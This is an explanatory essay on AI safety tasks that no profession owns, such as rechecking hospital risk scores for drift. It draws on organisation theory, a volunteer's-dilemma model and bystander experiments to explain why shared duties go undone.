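# AI safety duties that fall between professions and are owned by no one

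## What it means for a safety duty to have no owner

Many AI safety tasks need the skills of more than one profession, and organisations often agree that such a task matters but leave it undone. Hospital software is an ordinary example. Many hospitals run a program that uses a patient's electronic record to calculate a risk score, which estimates how likely the patient is to get worse. Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health records and had 41.3% of the inpatient market in 2025, offers several such scores. As Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic trains these models on data from a small number of hospitals and then offers them to others, either ready-made or adjusted with the customer's own data.

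Suppose a hospital takes the ready-made version. Its IT department turns the score on and connects it to the wards, and nurses and doctors start to act on it. A high deterioration score can bring a rapid response team to the bedside, and an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, prompts earlier antibiotics and fluids. At RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, the deterioration alerts now go straight to the rapid response teams (Pennic, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, 2026). Two years later, nobody has compared the imagined hospital's scores with what happened to its patients. The vendor assumes that its customers test locally. The IT department sees that the program runs without errors, and the clinicians assume that someone technical checked the scores' accuracy before they appeared on their screens.

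The check matters because models of this kind drift, meaning they become less accurate as the data or practice around them changes. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a 2026 review, lists changes in patient populations, clinical practice, coding habits and equipment among the causes. Suppose a model learned from old records that doctors order a certain blood test when they already suspect sepsis. If the hospital later starts ordering that test for everyone on admission, the order no longer carries any information, but the model still adds points for it. The program keeps running, and its numbers look much as they did before.

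Staff sometimes notice problems anyway. The University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) leaves open whether the model had got worse or the patients were sicker. Excess alerts are easier to notice than a score that stays low for a dying patient, because they interrupt people. At the University of Pennsylvania Health System, an algorithm that prompts cancer doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes became less accurate during the pandemic and failed hundreds of times to prompt them. A routine technical check uncovered the decline, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*.

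A recheck can also catch faults other than drift. British family doctors use a calculator called QRISK2 to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke. *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (Digital Health, 2016) notes that doctors and academics developed the algorithm and a software company, TPP, built it into its records system. In April 2016 TPP identified errors in the code mapping, the step that carries entries from the patient's record into the calculator. In a letter carried by Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, the NHS warned that scores might have been wrong since 2009. Doctors who typed in the patient's details by hand got correct results, as did users of the online version. The fault was in the connection between one group's algorithm and another group's software. The regulator, MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk to patients low.

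### Cross-cutting and unowned duties

A professional community is a group of people who share training, vocabulary, standards and a career ladder. Examples include security engineers and clinical engineers, who look after a hospital's equipment. A cross-cutting duty is a safety task that requires the knowledge or authority of at least two professional communities to be done well.

Rechecking the hospital score fits that definition. It takes statistics to calculate how often the score was right, and clinical knowledge to judge whether an event in the data was a real deterioration or a planned transfer to intensive care. The IT department controls the systems that hold the data, and only certain people may switch the score off. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a 2022 paper, names model developers, clinicians, IT professionals, biostatisticians and regulators as the parties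 who have to work together on this job.

A safety duty has no owner when people agree that somebody should do it, but no single person or team has the obligation to do it, the means to do it and accountability for it all at once. For example, a duty is unowned in a hospital where the IT department has the means, a committee answers to the board, and no one is obliged to start. The definition includes agreement because it isn't puzzling when a task that everybody thinks is pointless goes undone. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) use "responsibility vacuum" for AI maintenance work that several professions are involved in but none claims.

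### Three pairs of professions

The same difficulty turns up outside hospitals, and three pairs of professions show it well.

Security engineers protect computer systems from intruders by finding and repairing weaknesses, controlling who can log in and responding to break-ins. Machine-learning engineers collect data, train models and measure their accuracy on examples held back from training. The two professions share the task of defending against adversarial attacks, which deliberately manipulate a model's inputs or training data to make it misbehave. An attacker might alter a few pixels in a photograph so that a model misreads it, or plant doctored examples in a public dataset that a company will later train on. Neither attack requires a break-in. The altered photograph is submitted like any other user's, so the usual security tools don't stop it. The machine-learning engineer's accuracy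 test doesn't catch it either, because the test examples came from ordinary users and not from somebody looking for the model's weak spots.

Accessibility specialists make products usable by disabled people. They test websites and apps with screen readers (software that reads a page aloud), check that everything works from a keyboard, and ask for captions. AI governance staff write an organisation's rules for AI, keep a list of the systems in use, assess their risks, and approve or block their release. The task that falls between the two professions is making sure that an AI product's outputs, as well as its interface, work for disabled users. A chatbot may pass every screen-reader test and still describe a photograph wrongly to a blind user, who cannot see the mistake. The accessibility specialist may count that as a model problem, while the governance reviewer, working from a list of risks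 such as privacy and racial bias, may never have used a screen reader. NIST, the US standards agency, advises organisations in its AI risk playbook to give their AI staff incentives to work with existing accessibility functions.

Medical-device professionals, including clinical engineers, keep equipment such as scanners and infusion pumps safe. They inspect each machine on a schedule, calibrate it and act on recalls. Software professionals, including hospital IT staff, install programs, update them and keep them running. A prediction model falls between the two professions, which share the task of checking it after installation. It can harm a patient as a faulty pump can, but it has no casing with an inspection sticker, and the fact that it is running is little evidence that its predictions are right.

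One remedy for gaps like these is a technical standard, a document that sets out an agreed way of doing or measuring something and usually comes from a recognised standards body. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Most are developed within one profession, but a joint standard is meant to bind or guide two or more professions on a shared task. In January 2025 Jesse Ehrenfeld, a past president of the American Medical Association, told KFF Health News that medicine had no standard for monitoring an AI model in use.

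### Doing the work and answering for it

In everyday English, being "responsible" for a task can mean doing it or answering for it. Project managers separate the two meanings with a RACI chart (responsible, accountable, consulted, informed), which lists tasks down the side and people across the top. The University of Oxford's *RACI responsibility matrix* (2020), a guide for its staff, defines the responsible person as the one who does the work and the accountable person as the one who answers for it and can approve, reject or veto it. Several people may share the work, but only one person or post should be accountable for each task. UCSF's *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)*, which explains accountability as "The buck stops here", has the same rule.

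A named owner is one identified person or post that answers for a duty, whoever carries out the work. For example, an analyst might run the accuracy check every three months while the chief medical information officer answers for it. If the analyst leaves, the officer has to find another. Without a named owner, a conscientious analyst who likes the work might still run the check for years, but it could end when they leave because nobody has to replace them.

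But the chart has no column for money, skills or access to data, so an A can go to someone who lacks them. NIST wants the people who manage AI risks to be "empowered, responsible, and trained". The European Union's AI Act similarly requires whoever oversees certain AI systems to have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union*, a legal paper from 2024, points out that it's unclear who that would be in a hospital.

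### Four conditions that look alike from outside

A patient or a journalist looking at the imagined hospital sees only that two years passed without a check. At least four different situations could explain this.

The duty may never have been assigned. The project to install the score had a manager, a budget and an end date, but its task list ended the day the score went live, so no one was ever asked to do the recheck. This can happen even where the law requires the work, if it places the duty on "the hospital" and the hospital never assigns it to a person.

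A duty may also have no clear owner because the hospital has assigned it to several groups who each rely on the others. For example, the contract for an AI tool may make local testing the customer's job, while hospital policy requires the IT department to monitor the software "with the vendor" and a clinical committee has "performance" in its terms of reference. Each group can point to a document that gives the others some responsibility, so each has some reason to believe that the others are doing the work.

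In a third hospital, the duty is assigned to a quality officer who lacks the means to carry it out. The recheck is in her job description and she wants to do it, but she has no analyst, no access to outcome data and no power to switch the score off. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told KFF Health News that auditing just two models took eight to ten months and 115 hours of work. Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, doubted that any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use.

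Finally, someone with the power to approve the proposal may knowingly decline it. The reasons can be respectable. A small hospital may judge that another nurse would save more lives than a statistician, or may plan to retire the score in the spring. A less respectable reason is that a hospital that measures failures may then have to fix them or tell people about them. If the executive signs the refusal, he or she is at least accountable for the decision, even though nobody does the work.

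### Telling them apart

Auditors already have most of the tools. The 2021 *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework* from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, tells auditors to collect organisation charts, board charters and position descriptions, and to ask whether the organisation has the funds, staff and time to meet its goals for the system. It then tells them to interview managers, developers and users about who does what. For the hospital score, such evidence would look roughly like this.

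| Condition | Job descriptions and charts | Budget | Sign-off records | After a missed check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never assigned | No mention of the task | No line for it | Launch approval only | No one notices |
| Assigned to several | Several mentions, no single accountable post | Scraps in several departments, or none | Partial checks that cite another team's work | Each team names another |
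| Assigned without means | One clear name | No hours, tools or data access | Overdue entries, requests for help | The holder knew and had warned others |
| Knowingly declined | No mention, or a deleted entry | A request and a refusal | Minutes or a signed acceptance of the risk | The decision-maker knew, and nothing changes |

The last column is the most revealing, and an investigator can fill it in without waiting for an accident by picking a date when somebody should have checked the score but didn't, and asking who noticed the next morning. If a reminder went out and a manager followed up, the duty has an owner, whatever the chart shows. A year without incidents is much weaker evidence. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a US standard for auditing companies' financial controls, warns auditors that the absence of errors doesn't show that a control works, so they must test it directly. It also distinguishes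 a missing control from one whose performer lacks the "necessary authority or competence", which is similar to the distinction between a duty never assigned and one assigned without the means to carry it out.

A monitoring plan shows what an owned duty looks like on paper. According to *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology*, a 2026 review of AI in liver medicine, the plan should specify how often staff measure the model, which staff do it, what result triggers an escalation and what happens then, up to withdrawing the model. NIST also asks how the accountable person will deal with a change in accuracy, whether an adversary or a change in conditions caused it. A person who can answer by naming a budget and a contact probably owns the duty.

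An investigator who finds an empty job description and no budget line may still not know whether the hospital overlooked the task or avoided it, because a careful refusal isn't recorded in minutes. Emails and interviews may settle the question if they show that someone once proposed the task to a person who could have approved it. Underfunding a duty can also be a polite way to decline it, so the investigator needs to find out whether the budget holder saw the request and understood its purpose. Ownership can also lapse over time. For example, a hospital may appoint a capable owner, then lose the analyst in a round of cuts but keep the title on its organization chart.

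Knowing which of the four conditions applies isn't enough to identify the cause, because the conditions and causes don't match neatly. People may leave a duty undone because no single group knows enough to see it, because each group expects another to act, because those willing to act lack the power, or because the organisation benefits from the omission. A hospital may never have assigned the recheck because nobody on the project had heard of drift, or because someone who knew about drift wanted to keep the task list short.

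## What organisation theory and game theory predict

The four possible causes of a neglected duty are problems of knowledge, diffusion (each group leaves the task to another), authority and incentive, and they call for different remedies. Theories of why organisations leave shared work undone, developed long before hospitals bought prediction models, offer an explanation for each cause.

### Specialists who can't see the whole task

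Organisations divide work because specialists do it better, but they then have to coordinate the specialists. In 1967 the management scholars Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch published a comparison of six industrial companies. They used "differentiation" to mean that departments such as sales, production and research become less alike as each adapts to its own part of the outside world, and "integration" to mean getting those departments to work towards the same end. They compared senior executives' answers in questionnaires and interviews with each company's economic results. The most successful companies managed both, according to a summary by Talking About Organizations, a podcast on classic management research. Six companies make a small sample, and a company that is already doing well can more easily afford coordinators. But the finding suggests that a hospital can hire a better data scientist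 and a better clinical engineer and still be no better at a task that falls between their jobs.

Heath and Staudenmayer (2000), in *Coordination neglect*, trace coordination failures to ordinary people's ideas about organising. People who plan a joint task concentrate on dividing it up and give less thought to putting the pieces back together, which Heath and Staudenmayer call partition focus. They also tend to focus their effort on one highly specialised piece of a system whose pieces depend on each other. Under the "curse of knowledge", someone who knows a subject well finds it hard to take the view of someone who doesn't, and so explains it badly. Two specialists from different fields each have this difficulty with the other, and often nobody translates. Partition focus would produce a project plan that ends on the day the hospital's score goes live.

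Translation isn't always enough, though. Carlile (2004), in *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming*, distinguishes three kinds of boundary between specialists. At a syntactic boundary, people need only a common language, such as a price or a technical specification, to pass information across. A semantic boundary appears when something new makes the old words ambiguous, and people have to work out what the others now mean. At a pragmatic boundary, their interests also differ, and somebody has to give up a way of working they have invested in.

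A hospital could run into all three over the word "performance". If the IT department sends the clinical committee a monthly performance figure, the two groups have a common language. But the IT department may mean that the program was available 99.9% of the time, while the committee thinks the figure means that the scores were accurate. Clearing that up solves the semantic problem. If the accuracy figures are then poor, the hospital may have to raise the threshold for alerts. That would interrupt the nurses less but leave the doctors with more patients whose decline nobody flagged, a trade-off that agreeing on definitions won't resolve.

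In a working paper from the same year, *The Dynamics of Firm Knowledge and Competitive Advantage*, Carlile illustrates the boundaries with passenger jet engines. General Electric took the lead from Pratt & Whitney in the 1990s by selling engines at cost and earning its money from servicing them. An engine could cost over $10 million, so the plan depended on redesigning it to be easy to service. General Electric brought maintenance workers together with design engineers and let them press for changes, which altered who had a say in the design. Pratt & Whitney bought service companies too, but it didn't change its engines or its organisation to match. It made money servicing General Electric's engines and usually lost money servicing its own.

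General Electric changed its prices at the same time, so nobody can tell from this history how much the mechanics' advice was worth. The comparison is still useful because Pratt & Whitney owned the missing expertise but couldn't use it. In its pure form, the knowledge explanation covers only missing vocabulary and understanding. It implies that people would do the work if they understood it, so training, a translator or a joint standard should be enough. One of the other explanations is needed when specialists understand each other perfectly but still disagree about who should bear the burden.

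### Many hands

A person can fully understand drift and still leave the check to somebody else. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a related difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson adds in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that people in this position are less likely to see their own share of the responsibility, and that others are less likely to hold them to it.

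Some philosophers think this concedes too much. Braham and van Hees (2009) say in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that it is too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in principle. Thompson himself thinks that investigators can often find responsible individuals if they describe the failure narrowly enough. Perhaps no one person caused the environmental damage from a huge oil spill, but particular people failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, investigators at the hospital may be unable to say who is responsible for a patient's death, but they can find out who should have run the March accuracy check, or that the hospital never assigned it to anyone.

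The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996 and returned to it with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). In 1996 she found many hands at four levels. No one person in a software company makes all the decisions. Separate teams write separate modules and add software from elsewhere. The finished program depends on other programs, and all of them depend on hardware, so after an accident it can be hard to tell whether the code, the machine or the connection between them was at fault. Machine learning adds more hands. One group frames the problem and picks the data, another trains the model, and a third monitors it in use. The model itself may be adapted from one that a large technology company trained for general purposes.

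Cooper and colleagues also describe an excuse that works especially well for statistical software. They imagine a skin-cancer detector that its developers expect to be right 94% of the time. Any single mistake is then one of the expected 6%. If accuracy falls well below 94% after launch, the developers may call the decline a "bug" instead of admitting that negligence or a change in the patients caused it. This matters for an unowned duty because a wrong score by itself is not evidence that anybody skipped a check.

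### The volunteer's dilemma

The problem of many hands is mainly about blame after the event. It leads people to neglect a duty beforehand only if they expect others to act, or expect to escape blame if nobody does. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) modelled the expectation that others will act as a game and linked it to psychology experiments on bystanders who fail to help in emergencies.

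Suppose n groups could each do a task, and only one needs to. A group that does it loses c. If nobody does it, every group loses b, which is larger than c. The groups choose at the same time without talking to each other, and each abstains with probability q.

A group that acts loses c for certain. A group that abstains loses b only if the other n − 1 groups abstain as well, which happens with probability q^(n−1), so its expected loss is b × q^(n−1). If abstaining were the cheaper choice, every group would abstain, and then each would wish it had acted. If acting were cheaper, every group would act, and then any one of them could safely have stayed out. The groups have no reason to change their behaviour only when the two losses are equal:

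c = b × q^(n−1), and therefore q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The task goes undone when all n groups abstain, which has probability q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). Game theorists call the groups' behaviour here a symmetric mixed equilibrium. It is symmetric because every group abstains with the same probability, mixed because each chooses by chance, and an equilibrium because no group can do better by changing its behaviour alone. The chance can stand for whatever the other groups can't see, such as how busy a department is that month, so no group has to randomise deliberately.

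The table gives the probability that the task goes undone.

| Cost as a share of the group's own loss (c/b) | One group | Two groups | Three groups | Five groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 4% | 8.9% | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 35.4% | 42.0% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 64% | 71.6% | 75.7% |

Adding groups makes failure more likely, but its probability never exceeds c/b. So an easy task that matters a good deal to every group will usually get done, however many groups there are. Neglect is common only when c is close to b, the group's own loss if nobody does the task. A patient's injury counts towards b only as far as the group cares about it or has to answer for it. Involving many groups therefore makes matters worse when nobody can trace the harm to any one of them, because each group's own loss is then small. Free riding doesn't benefit the groups either, since each loses c on average, exactly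 what it would have lost by doing the task every time.

Two other consequences of the game fit the imagined hospital badly. With two groups and a c/b of 0.2, both groups do the check 64% of the time, so if the game explains missed checks, duplicated checks should be common too. The game also describes a single occasion. If three groups at the same c/b made a fresh choice every quarter, the chance that all of them would abstain eight times running is about four in a billion. Two years without a check makes more sense if each group has a settled, mistaken belief that the job belongs to another, and if nobody ever sees that the check didn't happen. The equilibrium instead assumes that every group knows the odds.

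Experiments give the formula mixed support. In *Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018), people played the game once in groups of three to about a hundred, and individual willingness to volunteer didn't fall steadily as the groups grew.

### Why naming one group can work, and when it can't

The same game has n other equilibria, in each of which exactly one group acts and the rest abstain. Diekmann (1993) points out in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* that players usually can't reach one of these without coordination, and naming a group supplies it. Suppose the hospital names its IT department. The other groups believe that IT will run the check, so they save c by staying out. IT knows that they will stay out, so it runs the check, because losing c is better than losing b. The probability of failure falls to zero without a threat or a bonus, and only one group runs the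 check.

The argument depends on IT's own figures. Suppose the check takes IT 30 units of effort, while a missed check creates only 10 for it because complaints about wrong scores go to the wards. IT would then skip the check even if it knew that no one else would do it, so naming IT as the owner would not get the check done. Naming IT may even do harm if clinicians had sometimes run the check themselves and now stop because they believe IT has taken it over, since no one would then run it at all.

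The hospital can fix this by giving IT an analyst, which lowers c, or by holding a manager accountable for a missed check, which adds a loss s for IT. IT then acts when c is less than b + s. With the figures above, s has to be more than 20. An appointment letter with no budget and no follow-up neither lowers c nor adds s.

People who would rather leave a task undone than do it themselves are not rare. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) formed groups in which everyone but one unlucky member received a $10 bonus, and any of the lucky ones could give up part of theirs so that the unlucky one got the rest of a bonus too. When only one person could help, and could do so anonymously, 21% refused at a cost of $1 and 40% at a cost of $4. Bergstrom and colleagues call them "no-not-me" types. Others volunteered at the first possible moment, between 15% and 36% depending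 on the cost and on whether the room would learn who had paid. An analyst who runs the accuracy check for years without being asked is probably one of these early volunteers. These results come from individuals deciding about $10 bonuses and may not carry over to departments, where it is usually harder to see what helping would take.

Sometimes one group is so clearly the right one to act that nobody needs to name it. Diekmann gives the example of three people who see someone drowning in a lake, only one of whom can swim. In the mixed equilibrium, the swimmer is the least likely to jump in, because each person must abstain just often enough to leave the others indifferent between acting and waiting. Diekmann found the opposite in an experiment where 328 students in Mannheim each made one choice for money. The analysis covered the 301 who had understood the payoffs. In pairs where acting cost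 one student 10 points and the other 50, the formula implied that the low-cost student would abstain half the time. Only 5% did, while 81% of the high-cost students left it to their partner.

Someone who can act at slightly less expense than others is less likely to do so in a larger group. In an experiment where one student gave up 40 points by acting and everyone else gave up 50, a third of the students who stood to lose only 40 abstained in pairs, but 70% abstained in groups of five. Cross-cutting duties are probably more like this experiment than the lake example, where one person is obviously the swimmer. Each profession has only part of what the recheck needs, so none is obviously best placed to do it.

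A cross-cutting duty also breaks the game's main assumption, that one volunteer is enough. Suppose the recheck needs both the statisticians and the clinicians. Each group gives up c by taking part, and both lose b unless both take part. If the clinicians stay out, the statisticians lose b whatever they do, so they stay out too and save c. If the clinicians take part, the statisticians join them, because c is less than b. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both groups take part and one where neither does. Putting the statisticians in charge of the recheck doesn't move the hospital from the second outcome to the first unless the appointment also lets them call on the clinicians' time.

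### Willing people without the power

The authority explanation concerns people in that position. Thompson observes that when an organisation comes to be badly designed, the people who knew of a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, and the people who had that power may not have known about the defect.

In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott explains how professions come to control some tasks and not others. He calls this control jurisdiction, and describes professions competing for it in the law, in public opinion and in the workplace. A profession wins a task by persuading people that its abstract knowledge is the right basis for understanding and treating the problem. It may win full control, or only a subordinate or advisory role. An accessibility specialist with only an advisory role can report that a chatbot describes photographs wrongly to blind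 users, but can't stop the company from releasing it.

Abbott's theory also helps to explain why professions turn work down. A profession's most admired members tend to be those whose work involves the least from outside the field, so ambitious people move away from mixed work. Rechecking a risk score is mixed work for everyone, since the statistician has to read patients' charts and the doctor has to clean data, and neither will impress many colleagues by doing it. This kind of refusal is closer to a problem of incentives than to a lack of authority, though the incentives act on the profession's members and not on the hospital. If Abbott is right, professions can be expected to compete for the AI duties that bring budgets and prestige, and leave the rest unclaimed.

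Companies often try to close such gaps with an "integrator", a manager whose formal job is to coordinate specialised units but who has no formal authority over them. According to *Organizational adaptation to interdependence shifts*, a study in the *Strategic Management Journal*, researchers have learned a good deal about how integrators help when people already know which units depend on each other, but much less about how they help when people don't. A newly installed AI tool can easily create dependencies that nobody knows about. Appointing an integrator could also help show whether the recheck is not happening because of a lack of knowledge or a lack of authority. An integrator who can help the doctors understand the statisticians should get the recheck going if the obstacle is knowledge, but not if it is authority.

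### Organisations that would rather not know

The explanations so far assume that everyone wants the check done, if only by somebody else, but some people may benefit from not knowing the result. In *The Logic of Strategic Ignorance* (2012), the sociologist Linsey McGoey argues that ignorance can be an asset because it helps people keep control of resources before a crisis and deny liability after it. This does not require a conspiracy, since a manager who suspects bad news can simply not commission the study that would confirm it.

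It could be rational for a hospital not to check whether its risk score is still reliable. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 30% chance the score has become unreliable. A check costs $20,000, and if it finds a fault the hospital will have to spend $200,000 on repairs. An undetected fault will cost the hospital $100,000 on average in complaints and claims, and patients will bear the rest of the harm. The hospital's expected cost is then $30,000 if it doesn't check and $80,000 if it does. Even if the check were free, the expected cost of checking would be $60,000. But if a law or an insurer raised the hospital's average cost for an undetected fault to $400,000, the expected cost of not checking would be $120,000, which is more than the $80,000 for checking.

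Credit-rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007 are a real case with the same structure. Investment banks paid the agencies to rate securities the banks wanted to sell. Thompson recounts that some of the agencies' analysts knew they were giving high ratings to nearly worthless securities, and that this business brought in almost half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse. Thompson thinks some executives surely knew as well, and doesn't excuse those who didn't. It was clear whose job the ratings were, and the analysts already understood the problem, so more training wouldn't have helped.

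One disaster can support several explanations at once. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, several government agencies shared oversight of drilling and none had overall authority, which looks like diffusion of responsibility. The main regulator also had the job of promoting the industry it regulated, which is an incentive problem. Yet Thompson also notes that many individuals had the knowledge and authority to change the practices behind the errors, and that pressure to save time and money evidently outweighed safety.

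Strategic ignorance is hard to prove from missing records and too easy to suspect, because a lack of evidence can seem to confirm it. A better test is to offer the missing knowledge for free. A hospital that simply didn't know about drift should welcome a university team's offer to recheck its score. If it refuses without another good reason, such as patient privacy, or accepts the results and shows them to no one, the incentive explanation becomes more plausible.

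### When overlap is useful

There is still a good case for some shared responsibility. In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued against treating every overlap between government agencies as waste. Engineers had long known that a system with spare parts can be much more reliable than any one of its parts, and Landau argued that the same holds for organisations. If one check misses 10% of faults, two independent checks miss 1% and three miss 0.1%. AI duties seem well suited to this kind of overlap because vendors and hospitals can detect different faults. A vendor with data from many hospitals may notice a weakness that one small hospital has too few patients to detect, while the hospital may find an error in its own records system that the vendor would not see.

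Unlike a car's second brake, a department may well do less when it knows that another department is checking, so their failures may not be independent. In the volunteer's dilemma, this effect can make a system less reliable when a group is added. With two groups and a c/b of 0.2, each group abstains 20% of the time, and the task goes undone 4% of the time. If a third group joined and all three kept to that rate of abstention, the failure rate would fall to 0.8%. In the equilibrium, however, each group now abstains 45% of the time, and the failure rate rises to 8.9%.

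Thompson admits that the extra oversight bodies he recommends add more hands, which raises the same problem. If overseers repeat the work of the people below them, the original difficulty returns, and then somebody has to oversee the overseers. He would therefore give each body a different, precisely defined job, with rules about which one prevails when they disagree. For the rating agencies, he favours a plan that the US Senate passed and Congress later dropped, under which an independent board would have chosen the agency for each new security. The board wouldn't have redone the ratings, but everyone would have known who had picked the agency.

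This suggests that a hospital's vendor and clinical engineers can both test the score, preferably with different methods, as long as one person is responsible for noticing when either test is missing. The hospital can accept Landau's argument about who does the work and still name one person to answer for it.

### Rival predictions

The four explanations differ most usefully in the remedies they imply. Naming an owner should be enough if the cause is diffusion of responsibility and the owner would lose more by neglecting the task than by doing it. It should achieve little if the owner doesn't understand the task, can't get the data, or works for an executive who is better off without the answer. A joint standard should help specialists who lack a common language, and may also reduce diffusion if it states who does what, but it doesn't provide a budget for the work.

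People's behaviour when circumstances change is better evidence of why a gap exists than their accounts of it. This is especially true for the incentive explanation, because people who gain from ignorance have a reason to claim it. One cause can also mask another. A hospital that trains its staff to recognise drift may find that each department now waits for the others to act, and if it then names an owner, it may find that its executives want to pay little for the work. A remedy that fails may therefore have removed a real cause and exposed another.

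| Explanation | Who knows of the gap | What people say about it | Which remedy should work | Which remedy should fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | No one, or each group knows a part | "We didn't know it could stop working" | Training, a translator between professions, a joint standard | Naming an owner who doesn't understand the task |
| Diffusion | Many know of the duty, but few know that no one is doing it | "We thought the other department did that" | Naming one group whose cost is lower than its own loss | Adding more groups with the same duty |
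| Authority | The people closest to the work | "We asked for the data and never got it" | A budget, access to data and the power to stop the system | More training, or a title without powers |
| Incentive | Someone senior knows, or has avoided finding out | Little on record, or "There's no evidence of a problem" | Making neglect cost more than the check and any repairs | A voluntary standard, or an owner who answers only to the people who gain |

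## Experiments on shared and assigned responsibility

According to the diffusion explanation, people who know that others could act are less likely to act themselves. Psychologists began testing this idea after newspapers reported that 38 neighbours had watched the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York and done nothing. There turned out to be no evidence of so many passive witnesses, but the story had already started a large field of research on bystanders.

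### A seizure over the intercom

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) invited students to discuss college life over an intercom, each alone in a room. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn, he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. His voice and all the others were recordings, so the student was the only real participant. The experimenters varied how many other people the student believed could hear, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the emergency.

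Eighty-five percent of the students who thought nobody else could hear reported the seizure before the victim's microphone went dead, compared with 62% of those who believed there was one other listener and 31% of those who believed there were four. The students who stayed in their rooms often had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students had been unable to decide what to do, rather than indifferent.

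A victim with five hesitant witnesses still has five chances of getting help. If each witness acts independently 31% of the time, the probability that at least one acts is 1 − 0.69^5, or 84%, almost the same as the 85% for a lone witness. But Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a lone witness would have acted in about half of cases and a group of five in none. The experiment is therefore better evidence that shared responsibility delays help than that it prevents it.

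Students in the larger groups said afterwards that they had known others were listening but that this had not affected what they did, although the timings suggest it had. If hospital staff are no better at noticing this influence on themselves, interviews with them will tend to understate the diffusion of responsibility.

In one version, the other listener introduced himself as a premedical student who had worked in an emergency ward. The students could reasonably have left the seizure to him, but all five who heard this version reported it. Five people are too few to settle whether an expert's presence discourages others from helping. Diekmann's student participants in Mannheim, however, usually left a task to a partner who could do it at much lower cost.

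### Fights on camera

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined the results of decades of bystander studies. On average, the presence of other people made individuals less likely to help by a small to medium amount, but the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. In an experiment by Fischer, described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those sitting with someone else. When he was large, the figures were 44% and 40%.

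Danger may matter because it makes the need for help obvious. If so, a drifting risk score is close to the worst case for getting someone to step in, since no one calls for help.

Evidence from real emergencies is more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied street-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm things down or help the victim. Each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would help by about 10%. The researchers defined help generously, counting even calming gestures, but the footage had no sound, so they missed anyone who only shouted at the attacker to stop.

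The footage and the intercom experiment conflict less than they seem to. The average clip showed about 16 bystanders, and fewer than four intervened, so most did nothing, though the victim usually got help. Philpot and colleagues point out that the footage can't show whether the same people would have been more willing to act if they had been alone.

People in a street can also see that the fight is still going on and that nobody has stepped in, whereas Darley and Latané's students were connected only by intercom and could not see whether anyone else was responding. The departments that share responsibility for a hospital's risk score have even less information, because the students could at least hear the seizure. Adding people makes a group safer only if some of them find out that the task has not been done.

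### Paying for a volunteer

Economists have run similar experiments with money at stake instead of an emergency. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people play the volunteer's dilemma once each. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. The table compares the predicted and actual results for groups of 3 and 15.

| Cost of volunteering | Group size | Predicted chance of no volunteer | Groups with no volunteer |
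|---|---|---|---|
| €5 | 3 | 35% | 33% |
| €8 | 3 | 72% | 59% |
| €5 | 15 | 48% | None of 6 |
| €8 | 15 | 79% | None of 6 |

People volunteered less in the groups of 15, at rates of 20% when the cost was lower and 11% when it was higher, but the theory predicts much lower rates of about 5% and 2%. There were only a few large groups, but other experiments had similar results. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) also found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups. That experiment ran for 20 rounds with groups of two to 12, and according to Kopányi-Peuker, the larger groups were still more likely to have a volunteer.

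Deadlines seem to help. Kopányi-Peuker also describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% of the groups succeeded, and in roughly two-thirds of those cases somebody volunteered only at the last moment. If a hospital has never set a date for its accuracy check, each department can keep waiting without ever deciding to refuse.

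An experiment with paid workers more closely resembles an office. For *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 people through a German online job platform to rate comments for hate speech. After the first batch, they told each worker that the team needed one volunteer to rate another 30 comments. If anyone agreed, everyone on the team would get a bonus of €0.90.

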